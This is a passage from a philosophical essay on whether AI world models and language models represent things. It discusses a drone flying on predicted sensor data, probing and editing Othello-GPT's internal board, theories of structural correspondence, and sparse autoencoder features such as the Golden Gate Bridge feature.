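In 2004 the philosopher Rick Grush proposed that brains contain emulators, circuits that predict what the senses will report after a movement. When someone reaches quickly for a cup, feedback from the eyes and arm arrives too late to guide the hand. So the brain sends a copy of the motor command to an emulator, whose prediction can guide the hand in the meantime. When the feedback arrives, it corrects the prediction. Grush borrowed a rule for this from control theory:

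$$\text{estimate} = \text{prediction} + K(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction})$$

$K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much to trust the measurement. If the emulator predicts that the hand is 30 cm from the cup, vision measures 26 cm, and $K$ is 0.25, the estimate is $30 + 0.25(26 - 30) = 29$ cm. Without feedback, the emulator can continue from its own predictions. Grush thinks this happens when someone imagines a movement while keeping still.

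Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, did something very similar with a real drone. Its controller alternated between 2.5 seconds with sensor data and 5 seconds without it as the drone flew along a corridor with obstacles. During each 5-second gap, the controller used positions and depth images predicted by its world model. The drone flew 24.7 metres in 27.9 seconds without a collision, and covered 76 per cent of the distance during the gaps. The average squared error of the predictions grew from 0.030 in the first half-second of a gap to 0.048 after 5 seconds, and fell again once the sensor data returned.

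In these gaps the controller uses the predicted wall to steer the drone around a real wall from which it receives nothing. A mere detector couldn't be used this way. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, mention William Ramsey's example of skin, which darkens in the sun but doesn't represent the sun. Nothing uses a suntan to deal with the sun when it isn't there. Ramstead and colleagues note that defenders of structural correspondence treat offline use like the drone's as one mark of representation, and also require that the system can exploit the correspondence to guide its behaviour and can detect errors.

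In a theory the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published in 1999, having the concept of a dog means having a simulator, which is a store of perceptual and other memories of dogs that can produce any number of particular simulations, such as a dog asleep or a dog chasing a ball. If he is right, a system must be able to simulate to have concepts, but being able to simulate may not be enough. Dreamer 4 can generate boats, but the experiments don't show that it has a separate, reusable simulator for boats.

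### Can the system find its own mistakes?

Mark Bickhard has argued that a system must itself be able to detect when its representations are wrong, and that it isn't enough that an observer can tell. Teleosemantics, by contrast, allows a frog's state to be false even if nothing in the frog ever registers the error. In Bickhard's view, representing something involves anticipating the result of an action. When that result doesn't occur, the system has detected an error without having to compare its representation with the world from outside.

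World models look well suited to this account because all they do is anticipate, but they can detect their errors only if the outcome comes from outside the model. While the Doom controller practised in the simulation, the memory network supplied both the anticipation and the outcome, so a vanishing fireball never counted as an error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a practical version of this point, that engineers still need real interaction or recordings kept out of training to evaluate what an agent has learned in imagination.

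Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tried to build a warning into the model itself. For each prediction, their network estimates the amount of supporting experience, $S$, and calculates its doubt as

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}$$

where $W$ is a constant. If $W$ is 2, then $S = 198$ gives a doubt of 0.01 and $S = 2$ gives a doubt of 0.5. The model raised an alarm before each of 20 falls in the environment it was modelling. A common alternative, which measures how spread out the predicted outcomes are, gave no warning of any of them. But this kind of doubt measures unfamiliarity. A prediction about a familiar situation can still be wrong, and one about an unfamiliar situation can be right, so doubt isn't the error detection that Bickhard has in mind.

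Even when a model's predictions can be compared with real outcomes, something has to determine which differences matter. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) worked with world models that generate convincing videos of a robot handling objects. Such a model may show an object snapping into the robot's gripper before the gripper has touched it. Whether the grasp happened matters more for the robot than most of the pixels, but the error changes only a small part of the image, so training that compares images pixel by pixel hardly penalises it. *GroundedDream* therefore added a network that learned to tell whole sequences of predictions from recordings with the same starting scene and actions. After practising in the improved model, the policies that control the robot succeeded on real tasks 20 percentage points more often than before practising, and 12 points more often than policies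 that had practised in the original model.

A failed prediction also doesn't determine what the error is about. If a model predicts a sensor reading of 0.7 and the sensor gives 0.5, the error is 0.2 whatever the sensor is attached to.

### One equation for a spring and a circuit

A simple example makes the problem precise. A weight hangs from a spring, with mass 1, damping 0.4 and stiffness 4 in standard units. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from its resting position, $x'$ its velocity and $x''$ its acceleration. Then

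$$x'' + 0.4x' + 4x = 0.$$

In the next room is an electrical circuit with inductance 1, resistance 0.4 and capacitance 0.25. If $q$ is the charge on its capacitor, the current is $q'$, and

$$q'' + 0.4q' + \frac{q}{0.25} = q'' + 0.4q' + 4q = 0.$$

These are the same equation. If someone pulls the weight to $x = 1$ and lets go, its position after $t$ seconds is

$$x(t) = e^{-0.2t}\left(\cos \omega t + \frac{0.2}{\omega}\sin \omega t\right), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{4 - 0.2^2} \approx 1.99.$$

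The weight swings to the other side and turns back after 1.58 seconds, at $x = -0.73$. If the capacitor starts with a charge of 1 and no current, its charge after 1.58 seconds is also $-0.73$. Pushing the weight has the same effect on $x$ as applying a voltage has on $q$.

Suppose we train a small network to predict the weight's motion. Recordings of the circuit would have given us the same numbers, and so the same finished network. Making the network more accurate wouldn't make it about the weight rather than the circuit, because it would become more accurate about both. A simulator of Minecraft is much more complex, so it fits far fewer things by accident, but it fits two copies of Minecraft equally well.

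Perhaps the network is about neither the spring nor the circuit. Ramstead and colleagues discuss a deflationary account on which the content that matters for explanation is mathematical. It says that the network computes the solution of an equation, and that talk of springs is only an informal gloss. This account fits the example well, but if a robot uses the network to catch the weight, the equation alone doesn't explain why the robot succeeds. We also have to mention how the numbers are connected to the weight, and the defender of original content will say that this connection makes the numbers about the weight.

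### What makes it a simulator of the spring?

One candidate is the sensors. Suppose a camera measures the weight's position as 1 and then switches off. The network predicts that the weight will be at $-0.73$ after 1.58 seconds, but before then someone grabs the weight and holds it at 0. The prediction is false of the spring, though it may happen to be true of the circuit. It seems natural to call the prediction a mistake, because it started from a reading of the spring.

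But current contact can't be the whole answer. If it were, moving the input cable from the camera to a charge meter would instantly turn the network into a simulator of the circuit, and the network could never confuse the weight with the circuit. Current contact also leaves the problem of distal content unsolved, because the camera's pixels are a nearer cause than the weight.

How the network's predictions are used helps settle whether they are about the weight or only the pixels. If the network controls a robot hand that catches the weight at its turning point, the hand succeeds only if the weight is there. But a network can also sense one object and act on another. Suppose the camera films the spring while the network operates a switch in the circuit, and the spring and circuit happen to oscillate in step. The information comes from the spring, but success depends on the charge in the circuit.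 Dretske's approach favours the spring as the object represented, while Millikan's favours the circuit, and the network's internal workings are compatible with either. This problem doesn't arise in most agents, because they act on the same object that they sense.

Training history is a third possible factor in determining content, but it can't be the only one. It lets us say that a network trained on the spring misrepresents a charge as a position when someone connects it to the circuit. But Zanatta and colleagues trained the drone's world models entirely in a virtual room with five slabs, then flew the drone in real corridors without further training. If history alone determined content, the drone's states would be about virtual slabs even while it steered around real obstacles.

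A defender of the historical account could reply that training gave the states a general content, such as "obstacle ahead", which also applies to real corridors. Some evidence supports this. A model trained with only one arrangement of slabs failed all three of its flights in an L-shaped corridor with industrial obstacles, while the three models trained with varied arrangements succeeded every time. As with the robot frog, learning can favour sensitivity to obstacles in general only if the arrangement varies. But the virtual room contained no physical obstacles, only data that engineers used to represent them. If the states are about obstacles because of what the engineers meant the data to represent, some of their content is borrowed.

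The engineers could also just declare what the network represents. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues that almost anything can represent anything if it is adequate for its user's purpose. An engineer can use the network as a model of the spring today and of the circuit tomorrow. That gives it only derived intentionality, and Pesonen accepts that theories of mental representation can't rely on such stipulation. He proposes that learning selects mental models because they support useful inferences about the current situation, and he drops the requirement that they have determinate reference. This is a sensible account of what the network does for the robot that catches the weight, but it doesn't determine which description is right when the information comes from one object and success depends on another.

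The most plausible answer combines three factors. Training explains what kind of thing the network can model, the sensors connect it to a particular spring, and the robot's actions give it something to be right or wrong about. The drawback is that content may be indeterminate when these factors support different interpretations.

### When the contact is gone

Suppose the camera breaks for good and the network continues from its own predictions. If content required current contact, the drone's states would lose their content at once. They would also have lost and regained it every few seconds before the break, which is hard to accept because they were guiding the drone past real obstacles. People can also think about a dog that died years ago.

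However, the network gradually loses track of *this* spring. If the weight had started at $-1$ instead of 1, the two predictions would at first have differed by 2. After 30 seconds they differ by at most about

$$2e^{-0.2 \times 30} \approx 0.005.$$

By then the network's current state depends on almost nothing about where the weight was when the camera failed. The network's parameters still reflect how springs of this kind behave, but its prediction is close to 0 wherever the weight was. That prediction is probably accurate, since the spring will have stopped moving too, but it would be just as accurate about a discharged circuit. A causal theorist can say that the state is still about this spring because it came from this spring, much as a very blurred photograph of Judy is still a photograph of Judy. Someone who thinks that content requires information will say that the network now represents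 at most how such springs behave in general.

Some simulations never had a particular target. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, released in October 2026, can generate a landscape made entirely of stained glass and let a user explore it for about a minute. No such place exists, so the simulation can't misrepresent it, although the simulated glass might still fail to behave like glass. The company suggests that agents could learn skills in worlds like these. Like the Doom controller, an agent trained only there would be shaped by whatever worked in the simulation. If someone then put it in a real greenhouse, it would interact with real glass for the first time. On Shea's theory, its states could come to be about that glass as it learned from its successes and failures.

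## Othello-GPT, a network that tracks a board it never sees

Dreamer 4 learned to simulate Minecraft from video of the game. A language model trained only on text gets no images of the things people write about, so it is less clear how it could learn to model them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this problem on a small scale by training a network with the same design as a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then searched the network's activity for a representation of the board.

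In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, but the list of moves doesn't include these changes.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, and its activity at each layer is a vector of 512 numbers per move. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens such as "C5", one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or any indication that C5 is next to C4 or that there is a board.

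After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, down from 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained on about 110,000 expert games had an error rate of 5.17 per cent. To check whether the network had just memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never encountered.

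### Reading the board and rewriting it

A probe is a small, separate network that researchers train to predict some fact from another network's activity. A linear probe for one square of the board calculates

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the activity vector and $W$ the probe's weights. The softmax function turns three scores, for empty, black and white, into probabilities that add up to 1.

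Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer of units got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, whereas guessing "empty" every time would get 47 per cent wrong. However, a program can work out the board from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe might work it out itself. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. It got about 26 per cent wrong, so the low error rate must depend mostly on what the trained network had learned.

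A good probe shows only that the activity meets the information condition. To test the use condition, the researchers edited the activity partway through the network's calculation until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original colour.

Suppose black is to move, and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, the move should become illegal, unless it traps discs along another line.

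Measured against the edited board, the edited network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In a second set of tests, the edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is especially good evidence that the network uses the board information, since it can't have learned which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

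So Othello-GPT's states meet both the information condition and the use condition. Millière and Buckner describe a further test that bears on misrepresentation, which they apply to grammar but which would work here too. We would find a game where the network predicts an illegal move, and check whether the probe decodes the wrong colour for a relevant square. If correcting that colour in the network's internal state removed the illegal prediction, we would have evidence that a false state caused the mistake. But calling the state false assumes that it is supposed to match the board, and a theory of content still has to explain why.

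### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Earlier researchers had looked for black and white, and the failure of their linear probes had suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way.

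Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. The disc is then black if $mt = 1$ and white if $mt = -1$. Suppose a linear probe tries to detect black discs by checking whether $am + bt + c$ is positive. For black discs, on black's turn and on white's, we need

$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

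which add up to $2c > 0$. For white discs we need

$$-a + b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b + c < 0,$$

which add up to $2c < 0$. No value of $c$ satisfies both, so a linear probe can't recover the colours from $m$ and $t$, even though $m$ and $t$ determine them.

When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. They could also change a disc's owner just by adding a multiple of one direction to the activity:

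$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

This edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, left an average of 0.02. The same simple direction works in many games, so these results are hard to attribute to a lucky adjustment of hundreds of numbers.

Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our own categories onto a network, and this warning also applies to content. Othello-GPT never receives any information about colour, so "black disc" is a poor description of what its states might be about. "Disc of the player whose turn it is" fits the edits better.

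### One board or many local rules

From around move 30, Othello-GPT often settles on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first get the whole board right. A programmer would probably make an Othello program work in the opposite order, updating the board after each move and then working out the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board still changed the network's predictions in this part of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use more than one method at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such parallel mechanisms as evidence that any understanding language models have is radically different from ours.

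Millière and Buckner also report 2024 work by jylin04 and colleagues and by Vafa and colleagues, which suggests that Othello-GPT has learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate local rules that sometimes conflict but usually give the right answer when combined. A coherent model of the game would be consistent with facts about the whole board. For example, it would predict the same legal moves after any two sequences that lead to the same position with the same player to move. A collection of local rules doesn't guarantee this consistency.

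In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

These results are compatible, because local rules can fill in the board accurately most of the time, and the edits show that the network then uses what the rules have filled in. But the rules make it less plausible that the network has a single map of the board rather than many states that each track one square. Millière and Buckner also say there is no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves.

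### What it is for two structures to match

The difference between a map and a set of detectors matters for structural correspondence theories. A map of France represents Lille as north of Lyon because the dot for Lille is nearer the top. These theories hold that states inside a brain or network can represent things in a similar way. According to Artiga (2026), some critics would eliminate the notion of representation, and defenders of these theories respond by trying to identify processes that we can't easily explain without it.

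Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, defines the match by means of a function. Let $V$ be a set of internal states with a relation $R$ among them, and $D$ a set of things with a relation $S$. A function $f$ from $V$ to $D$ preserves the structure if, for any states $x$ and $y$,

$$R(x, y) \iff S(f(x), f(y)).$$

On the map, $R$ is the relation "nearer the top than" and $S$ is the relation "north of". Mallory used to require each state to correspond to a different thing, but now allows several states to stand for the same thing, since a system may have more than one representation of it.

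The relation among the states need not resemble the relation among the things they represent. Rats have neurons called place cells, each most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected, so strength of connection corresponds to closeness in space.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. The same problem affects any theory on which content is just a match in structure.

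Take three internal states, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose that $a$ excites $b$ and $b$ excites $c$, with no other excitation among them. Then

$$R = \{(a,b), (b,c)\}.$$

Now choose any three objects, such as a teapot, a shoe and the Moon, and let

$$f(a) = \text{teapot}, \quad f(b) = \text{shoe}, \quad f(c) = \text{Moon}.$$

To get a matching relation among the objects, we simply replace each state in $R$ with its object:

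$$S = \{(\text{teapot}, \text{shoe}), (\text{shoe}, \text{Moon})\}$$

$R$ holds for exactly two of the nine ordered pairs of states, and $S$ holds for exactly the corresponding two pairs of objects, so the structures match perfectly. We could have assigned the objects in any of six ways and found a suitable $S$ each time. The same method works for any number of states, as long as there are at least as many objects. So a match in structure shows only that there are enough objects.

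One reply is that $S$ is only a list of pairs, and that we should count only natural relations such as "north of" or "heavier than". This excludes most matches but leaves many. For example, three states that differ in how active they are match any three objects of different weights, with "heavier than" as the relation, and any three people of different ages, with "older than" as the relation.

### A correspondence that the system exploits

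Nicholas Shea's solution is that a correspondence determines content only if the system exploits it and doing so helps explain the system's success. Williams (2025) divides this condition into two requirements in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its states. Slight differences in colour among a person's neurons might match some relation in the person's surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the match can't contribute to content. Second, the system's success must depend on how closely the two structures match. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain could match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. Rats seem to meet both requirements,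 since in several models of how they plan routes, the brain uses the connections among place cells to find a short path.

The teapot, the shoe and the Moon fail the second requirement for Othello-GPT. Its predictions would be just as good if someone broke the teapot, but they do depend on whether its internal board matches the game. If an edit changes one disc on that internal board, the network predicts the moves for a different position and makes roughly 2.7 errors about the actual game.

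It is less certain that Othello-GPT meets the first requirement, because each edit changes the state for one square, while the theory is about relations among states. However, the effect of an edit depends on the other squares. Turning a white disc black makes a move illegal only if the discs around it are in the right places. Later layers must therefore combine the states for squares on the same line, so a relation among these states corresponds to lying on a line and affects the output. Millière and Buckner also regard Othello-GPT as a clear case of an exploited correspondence.

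Another possible correspondence, between the geometry of the probes and that of the board, is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights for each square and found that they formed a rough grid, like the board. But a jumbled version of the grid also appeared for the network with random weights, and the edits don't show that the network uses this geometry. Mallory argues that a relation can represent something only if some operation in the system responds to it. Attention in language models is such an operation, since it computes how similar pairs of vectors are. Language models could therefore use a geometry of this kind, but this doesn't show that they do.

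Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, also require offline use, like the drone's, and the ability to detect errors. Othello-GPT works without a board, but after training it gets no feedback about its predictions. Its later layers tend to undo an edit, which is a correction of sorts, but this only restores agreement with the list of moves. Lee and Calder allow for other kinds of representation, so failing these requirements wouldn't show that the network's states have no content.

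A more serious problem is that exploitation leaves some correspondences undecided. If we rotate the Othello board by 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same, and every legal game becomes another legal game, with C5 becoming F4 and A1 becoming H8. If two friends labelled the squares from the opposite corner to everyone else, the network would predict their moves just as well, but its state for A1 would correspond to the corner that other players call H8. Only our notation connects the state with one corner rather than the other, so the network's structure alone gives its states, at most, content about how squares are related.

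### Egan's objection

The philosopher Frances Egan defends the deflationary account that treats talk of springs as an informal gloss and would treat talk of boards the same way. On this view, Shea's repair makes content depend on what is convenient for explanation. We can describe Othello-GPT as turning a sequence of tokens into 64 values, and these values into a set of permitted tokens. Calling the values discs helps us because we know the game. If we had first met the same rules in a puzzle about lamps that switch between red and green, we would have said the network represents lamps.

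Shea can reply that his conditions don't depend on anyone's convenience. Changing one of the 64 values spoils the predictions whether or not anyone wants to explain them, and the training determines what counts as success. This is a good reply to the charge that we can assign any content we like, but it doesn't help us choose between discs and lamps, because the same facts about success fit both descriptions.

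This matters less for Othello-GPT than it might seem, because the network tracks a position in an abstract game, which someone could play just as well with lamps as with discs. A computer program generated the 20 million games, and no one placed any discs on a physical board. It would be a much bigger problem if we couldn't say whether a state was about a city or about something else with the same structure.

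### From the board to the world

Othello-GPT's task also differs from a language model's because a list of moves completely determines the board, and the board determines which moves are legal. A network that predicts legal moves perfectly therefore has to track the board or something equivalent to it. A collection of sentences about Poland, however, doesn't determine what Poland is like, since some may be false or out of date.

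Even so, models that learn from text have internal structures that match the world in some respects. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave three language models prompts containing colour words. They compared the resulting activity with a standard system that arranges colours in three dimensions by how similar they look. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read dates and places from the activity of two other language models. Along certain directions in that activity, events were arranged in chronological order.

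Williams argues that such matches don't show that a model represents colours or places. The words "turquoise" and "navy" occur in patterns that partly reflect how the colours look. If the model exploits a match with these patterns, its match with the colours could be a side effect. The Othello experiments can't show whether the model exploits a match with the board or with the patterns in the lists of moves, because the rules tie the two so closely together.

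A language model can predict text accurately and still be wrong about the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but right about what people write. If its training rewarded only accurate predictions of text, its answer counts as a success. Williams thinks training on human ratings may change this standard.

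A model could still use facts about the world to predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capital and then change it. Williams proposes a test for cases where the facts differ from the most common associations in text. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could shift a model's internal structure towards the real relations between countries and capitals, and separately towards the associations in text. If the model uses the real relations, the first shift should improve its predictions more, even when researchers measure success by the probability of the text.

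Chen and colleagues did part of such a test in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, then pushed the models' activity towards or away from a city's true position. Pushing it away made the models significantly worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. This shows that the models use something related to location. But as Williams points out, the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text. The researchers also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activity matched patterns in text.

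### When different models match each other

The similar internal geometries of different models might also be evidence of a connection with the world. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and calculate how similar each model's vectors are to one another. If $f(x_i)$ is a model's vector for input $x_i$, a simple measure is the dot product:

$$K_{ij} = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

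Suppose one model has the vectors $(1, 0)$ for dogs, $(0.8, 0.6)$ for wolves and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for cars, and another has $(0, 1)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$. The second model's vectors are the first's rotated by 90 degrees, so the numbers differ but the dot products are the same: 0.8 for dogs and wolves, $-0.6$ for dogs and cars, and 0 for wolves and cars.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses this kind of similarity to argue that language models have a kind of reference. For example, researchers have extracted a bilingual dictionary by matching the internal structures of English and German models, without giving any translations. According to Søgaard, this wouldn't have been possible if the models had learned only how words relate to one another. Other researchers have matched language models with vision models and with recordings of brain activity.

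The first step of this argument is doubtful. If "Hund" is related to "Katze" and "Wolf" in German much as "dog" is related to "cat" and "wolf" in English, relations among words may be enough to match the two languages. The match with vision models is more impressive, because their inputs aren't words. But as with the spring and the circuit, a match doesn't determine what either model is about.

Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, to a representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself. He claims empirical support only for the weak kind. He also thinks reference has more than one source. Internal structure may be enough for colours, but a name more likely gets its reference from a chain of speakers who passed it on.

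The models may also be less similar than researchers had reported. Landau and Keren report a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Many of these similarities disappeared when Gröger's team corrected for this, although some in local structure remained.

### A grid without a grid-like format

Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, accepts that language models represent the world, but doubts that they do so the way people do. He distinguishes what a system represents from the format of its representations, which depends on what operations the system can perform on them and what those operations leave unchanged. A list, unlike a set, has an order, so we can ask which item comes third. A graph, such as a network of stations and railway lines, has more structure than either. A photograph of a graph contains the same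 information, but we can't add a station to the photograph and rely on its connections to stay in order.

Klein argues that human language requires formats with more structure than a list, and that the basic design of today's language models supports lists at best. His examples come from an early, very simple GPT model, but he thinks more sophisticated models work in much the same way. Sprevak and Fallon summarise his 2026 article as arguing that language models can represent complex structures, but that the formats they use are remarkably simple compared with ours.

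Othello-GPT illustrates the distinction between representing a grid and having a grid-like format. Its activity vector is a sum of directions for the squares, and a sum has no rows or columns. The grid appears only in how later layers combine the squares. Klein allows that a system can build a complex format out of simpler ones by adding the right operations, so those layers might supply a grid-like format, but only if they treat lines of discs the same way everywhere on the board. If the network has a separate rule for each corner, as the evidence for a bag of heuristics suggests, it can represent the grid without having a grid-like format.

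## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model

The researchers who found the board inside Othello-GPT had to decide in advance what to look for and train a probe for each square. This is harder with a large language model, because nobody has a list of everything it might represent. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that produced feature 602, doesn't need such a list. It first finds directions in the model's activity, and people then work out what each one responds to.

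The best-known feature of this kind responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported finding it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Stronger models have long since replaced Sonnet, but philosophers still discuss this feature when they ask what such models represent.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

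Let $x$ be the activity in one layer of the model as it processes one token. The autoencoder first calculates how active each feature is:

$$z_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction feature $i$ reads from, and $c_i$ is a constant. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, adding up the directions $d_i$ that the features write, as in the search that found feature 602.

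Training adjusts the directions and constants to lower the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The first part measures how badly the autoencoder has rebuilt $x$. The second part is a penalty on active features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the activations of Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. The autoencoders' reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the features may miss up to 35 per cent of that variation.

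Researchers look for so many features because they suspect that networks represent more things than they have dimensions, which is called the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents bridges by the activity $(1, 0)$, recipes by $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and sonnets by $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Three topics fit into two neurons, but neither neuron stands for a single topic. If a text mentions both a bridge and a recipe, the activity is $(0.5, 0.87)$. The two topics interfere with each other, because the dot product of this activity with each topic's direction is only 0.5, instead of the 1 it would be if that topic appeared alone. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that overlap between two features' directions matters only to the extent that both features are active together.

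The penalty also influences which features the autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) describes how a larger autoencoder may replace features for colours and shapes with features for their combinations. Suppose the model represents "blue" and "square" by two perpendicular directions of length 1. To rebuild the activity for a blue square, the autoencoder can use both features at strength 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or a single "blue square" feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The combined feature incurs a smaller penalty even if the model only ever represents a blue square by adding the two directions. Similarly, a feature for women's names may stop responding to "Lily" once another feature covers that name. An autoencoder's features are therefore only indirect evidence of what the language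 model's own states are.

### What activates the bridge feature

When the bridge feature is strongly active, the text almost always refers to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and in each language this feature was on average more active than any other. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on activity from text.

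The information condition here involves both how likely the bridge is to be the topic when the feature is active and how likely the feature is to be active when the bridge is the topic. To estimate the first probability, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model rate about a thousand examples from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3. Examples that activated the feature strongly got high ratings, but those that activated it weakly often involved other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. They found the second probability much harder to measure, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

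*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by the researchers' own ratings, the median text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples is like calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues note that the strongest activity has the most effect on what the model does, which is a reason to pay it more attention. But we still need to know what the weak activity means. Weak activity for another landmark is a tentative mistake if strength indicates how sure the model is that the bridge is the topic, but it is correct if strength indicates how closely the topic is related to the bridge.

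### Forcing the feature on

Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its highest normal activity. Anthropic reports that Claude usually says it has no physical form when asked about it, but with the feature forced on, it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The company let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it suggested spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

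So the feature can affect the model's output in a way that fits its label. However, the use condition concerns what the model does with the feature in normal operation, when the feature never comes close to this level. Grindrod notes that forcing features to such high levels often breaks a model, which may then keep repeating the same word.

Another feature in the same model provides better evidence that the model uses such features in normal operation. It responds to the names of computer functions that add numbers, including functions that add by calling another function. When the model computes the result of such a function, this feature is among the ten that contribute most to the answer. Templeton and colleagues also artificially activated it while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum.

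Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that researchers have focused too much on what activates features and too little on what features do. A feature reads from a direction $e_i$ and writes to a direction $d_i$, which can differ from $e_i$. In Llama 3.1, features in early layers mostly detect incoming tokens, while those in late layers mostly promote particular tokens in the output.

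To measure a feature's effect, Liu and Deng removed its contribution from the activity:

$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

They did this for features whose weights suggested that they promote a group of related tokens, such as "ice", "frozen" and "freezer", and then measured how much the main token's score changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features without such a group. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200.

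These experiments come closer to the use condition than the bridge demonstration does because they remove activity that was already there. They also make an old disagreement more pressing. To determine what the frog's visual state represents, Neander looked to what the visual system responds to, and Millikan looked to what the snapping mechanism needs. If a feature responds to one thing but its downstream effects concern another, it may have different contents under the two approaches.

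### Features or neurons?

Templeton and colleagues found little resemblance between their features and single neurons. For 82 per cent of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Most researchers in the field had come to think that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that only a method like the sparse autoencoder could separate them.

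In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks combine unrelated things in a single neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This is a practical version of the disjunction problem. "Cat or car" looks like an arbitrary mixture until someone finds the common property, just as flies and pellets are all small, dark and moving.

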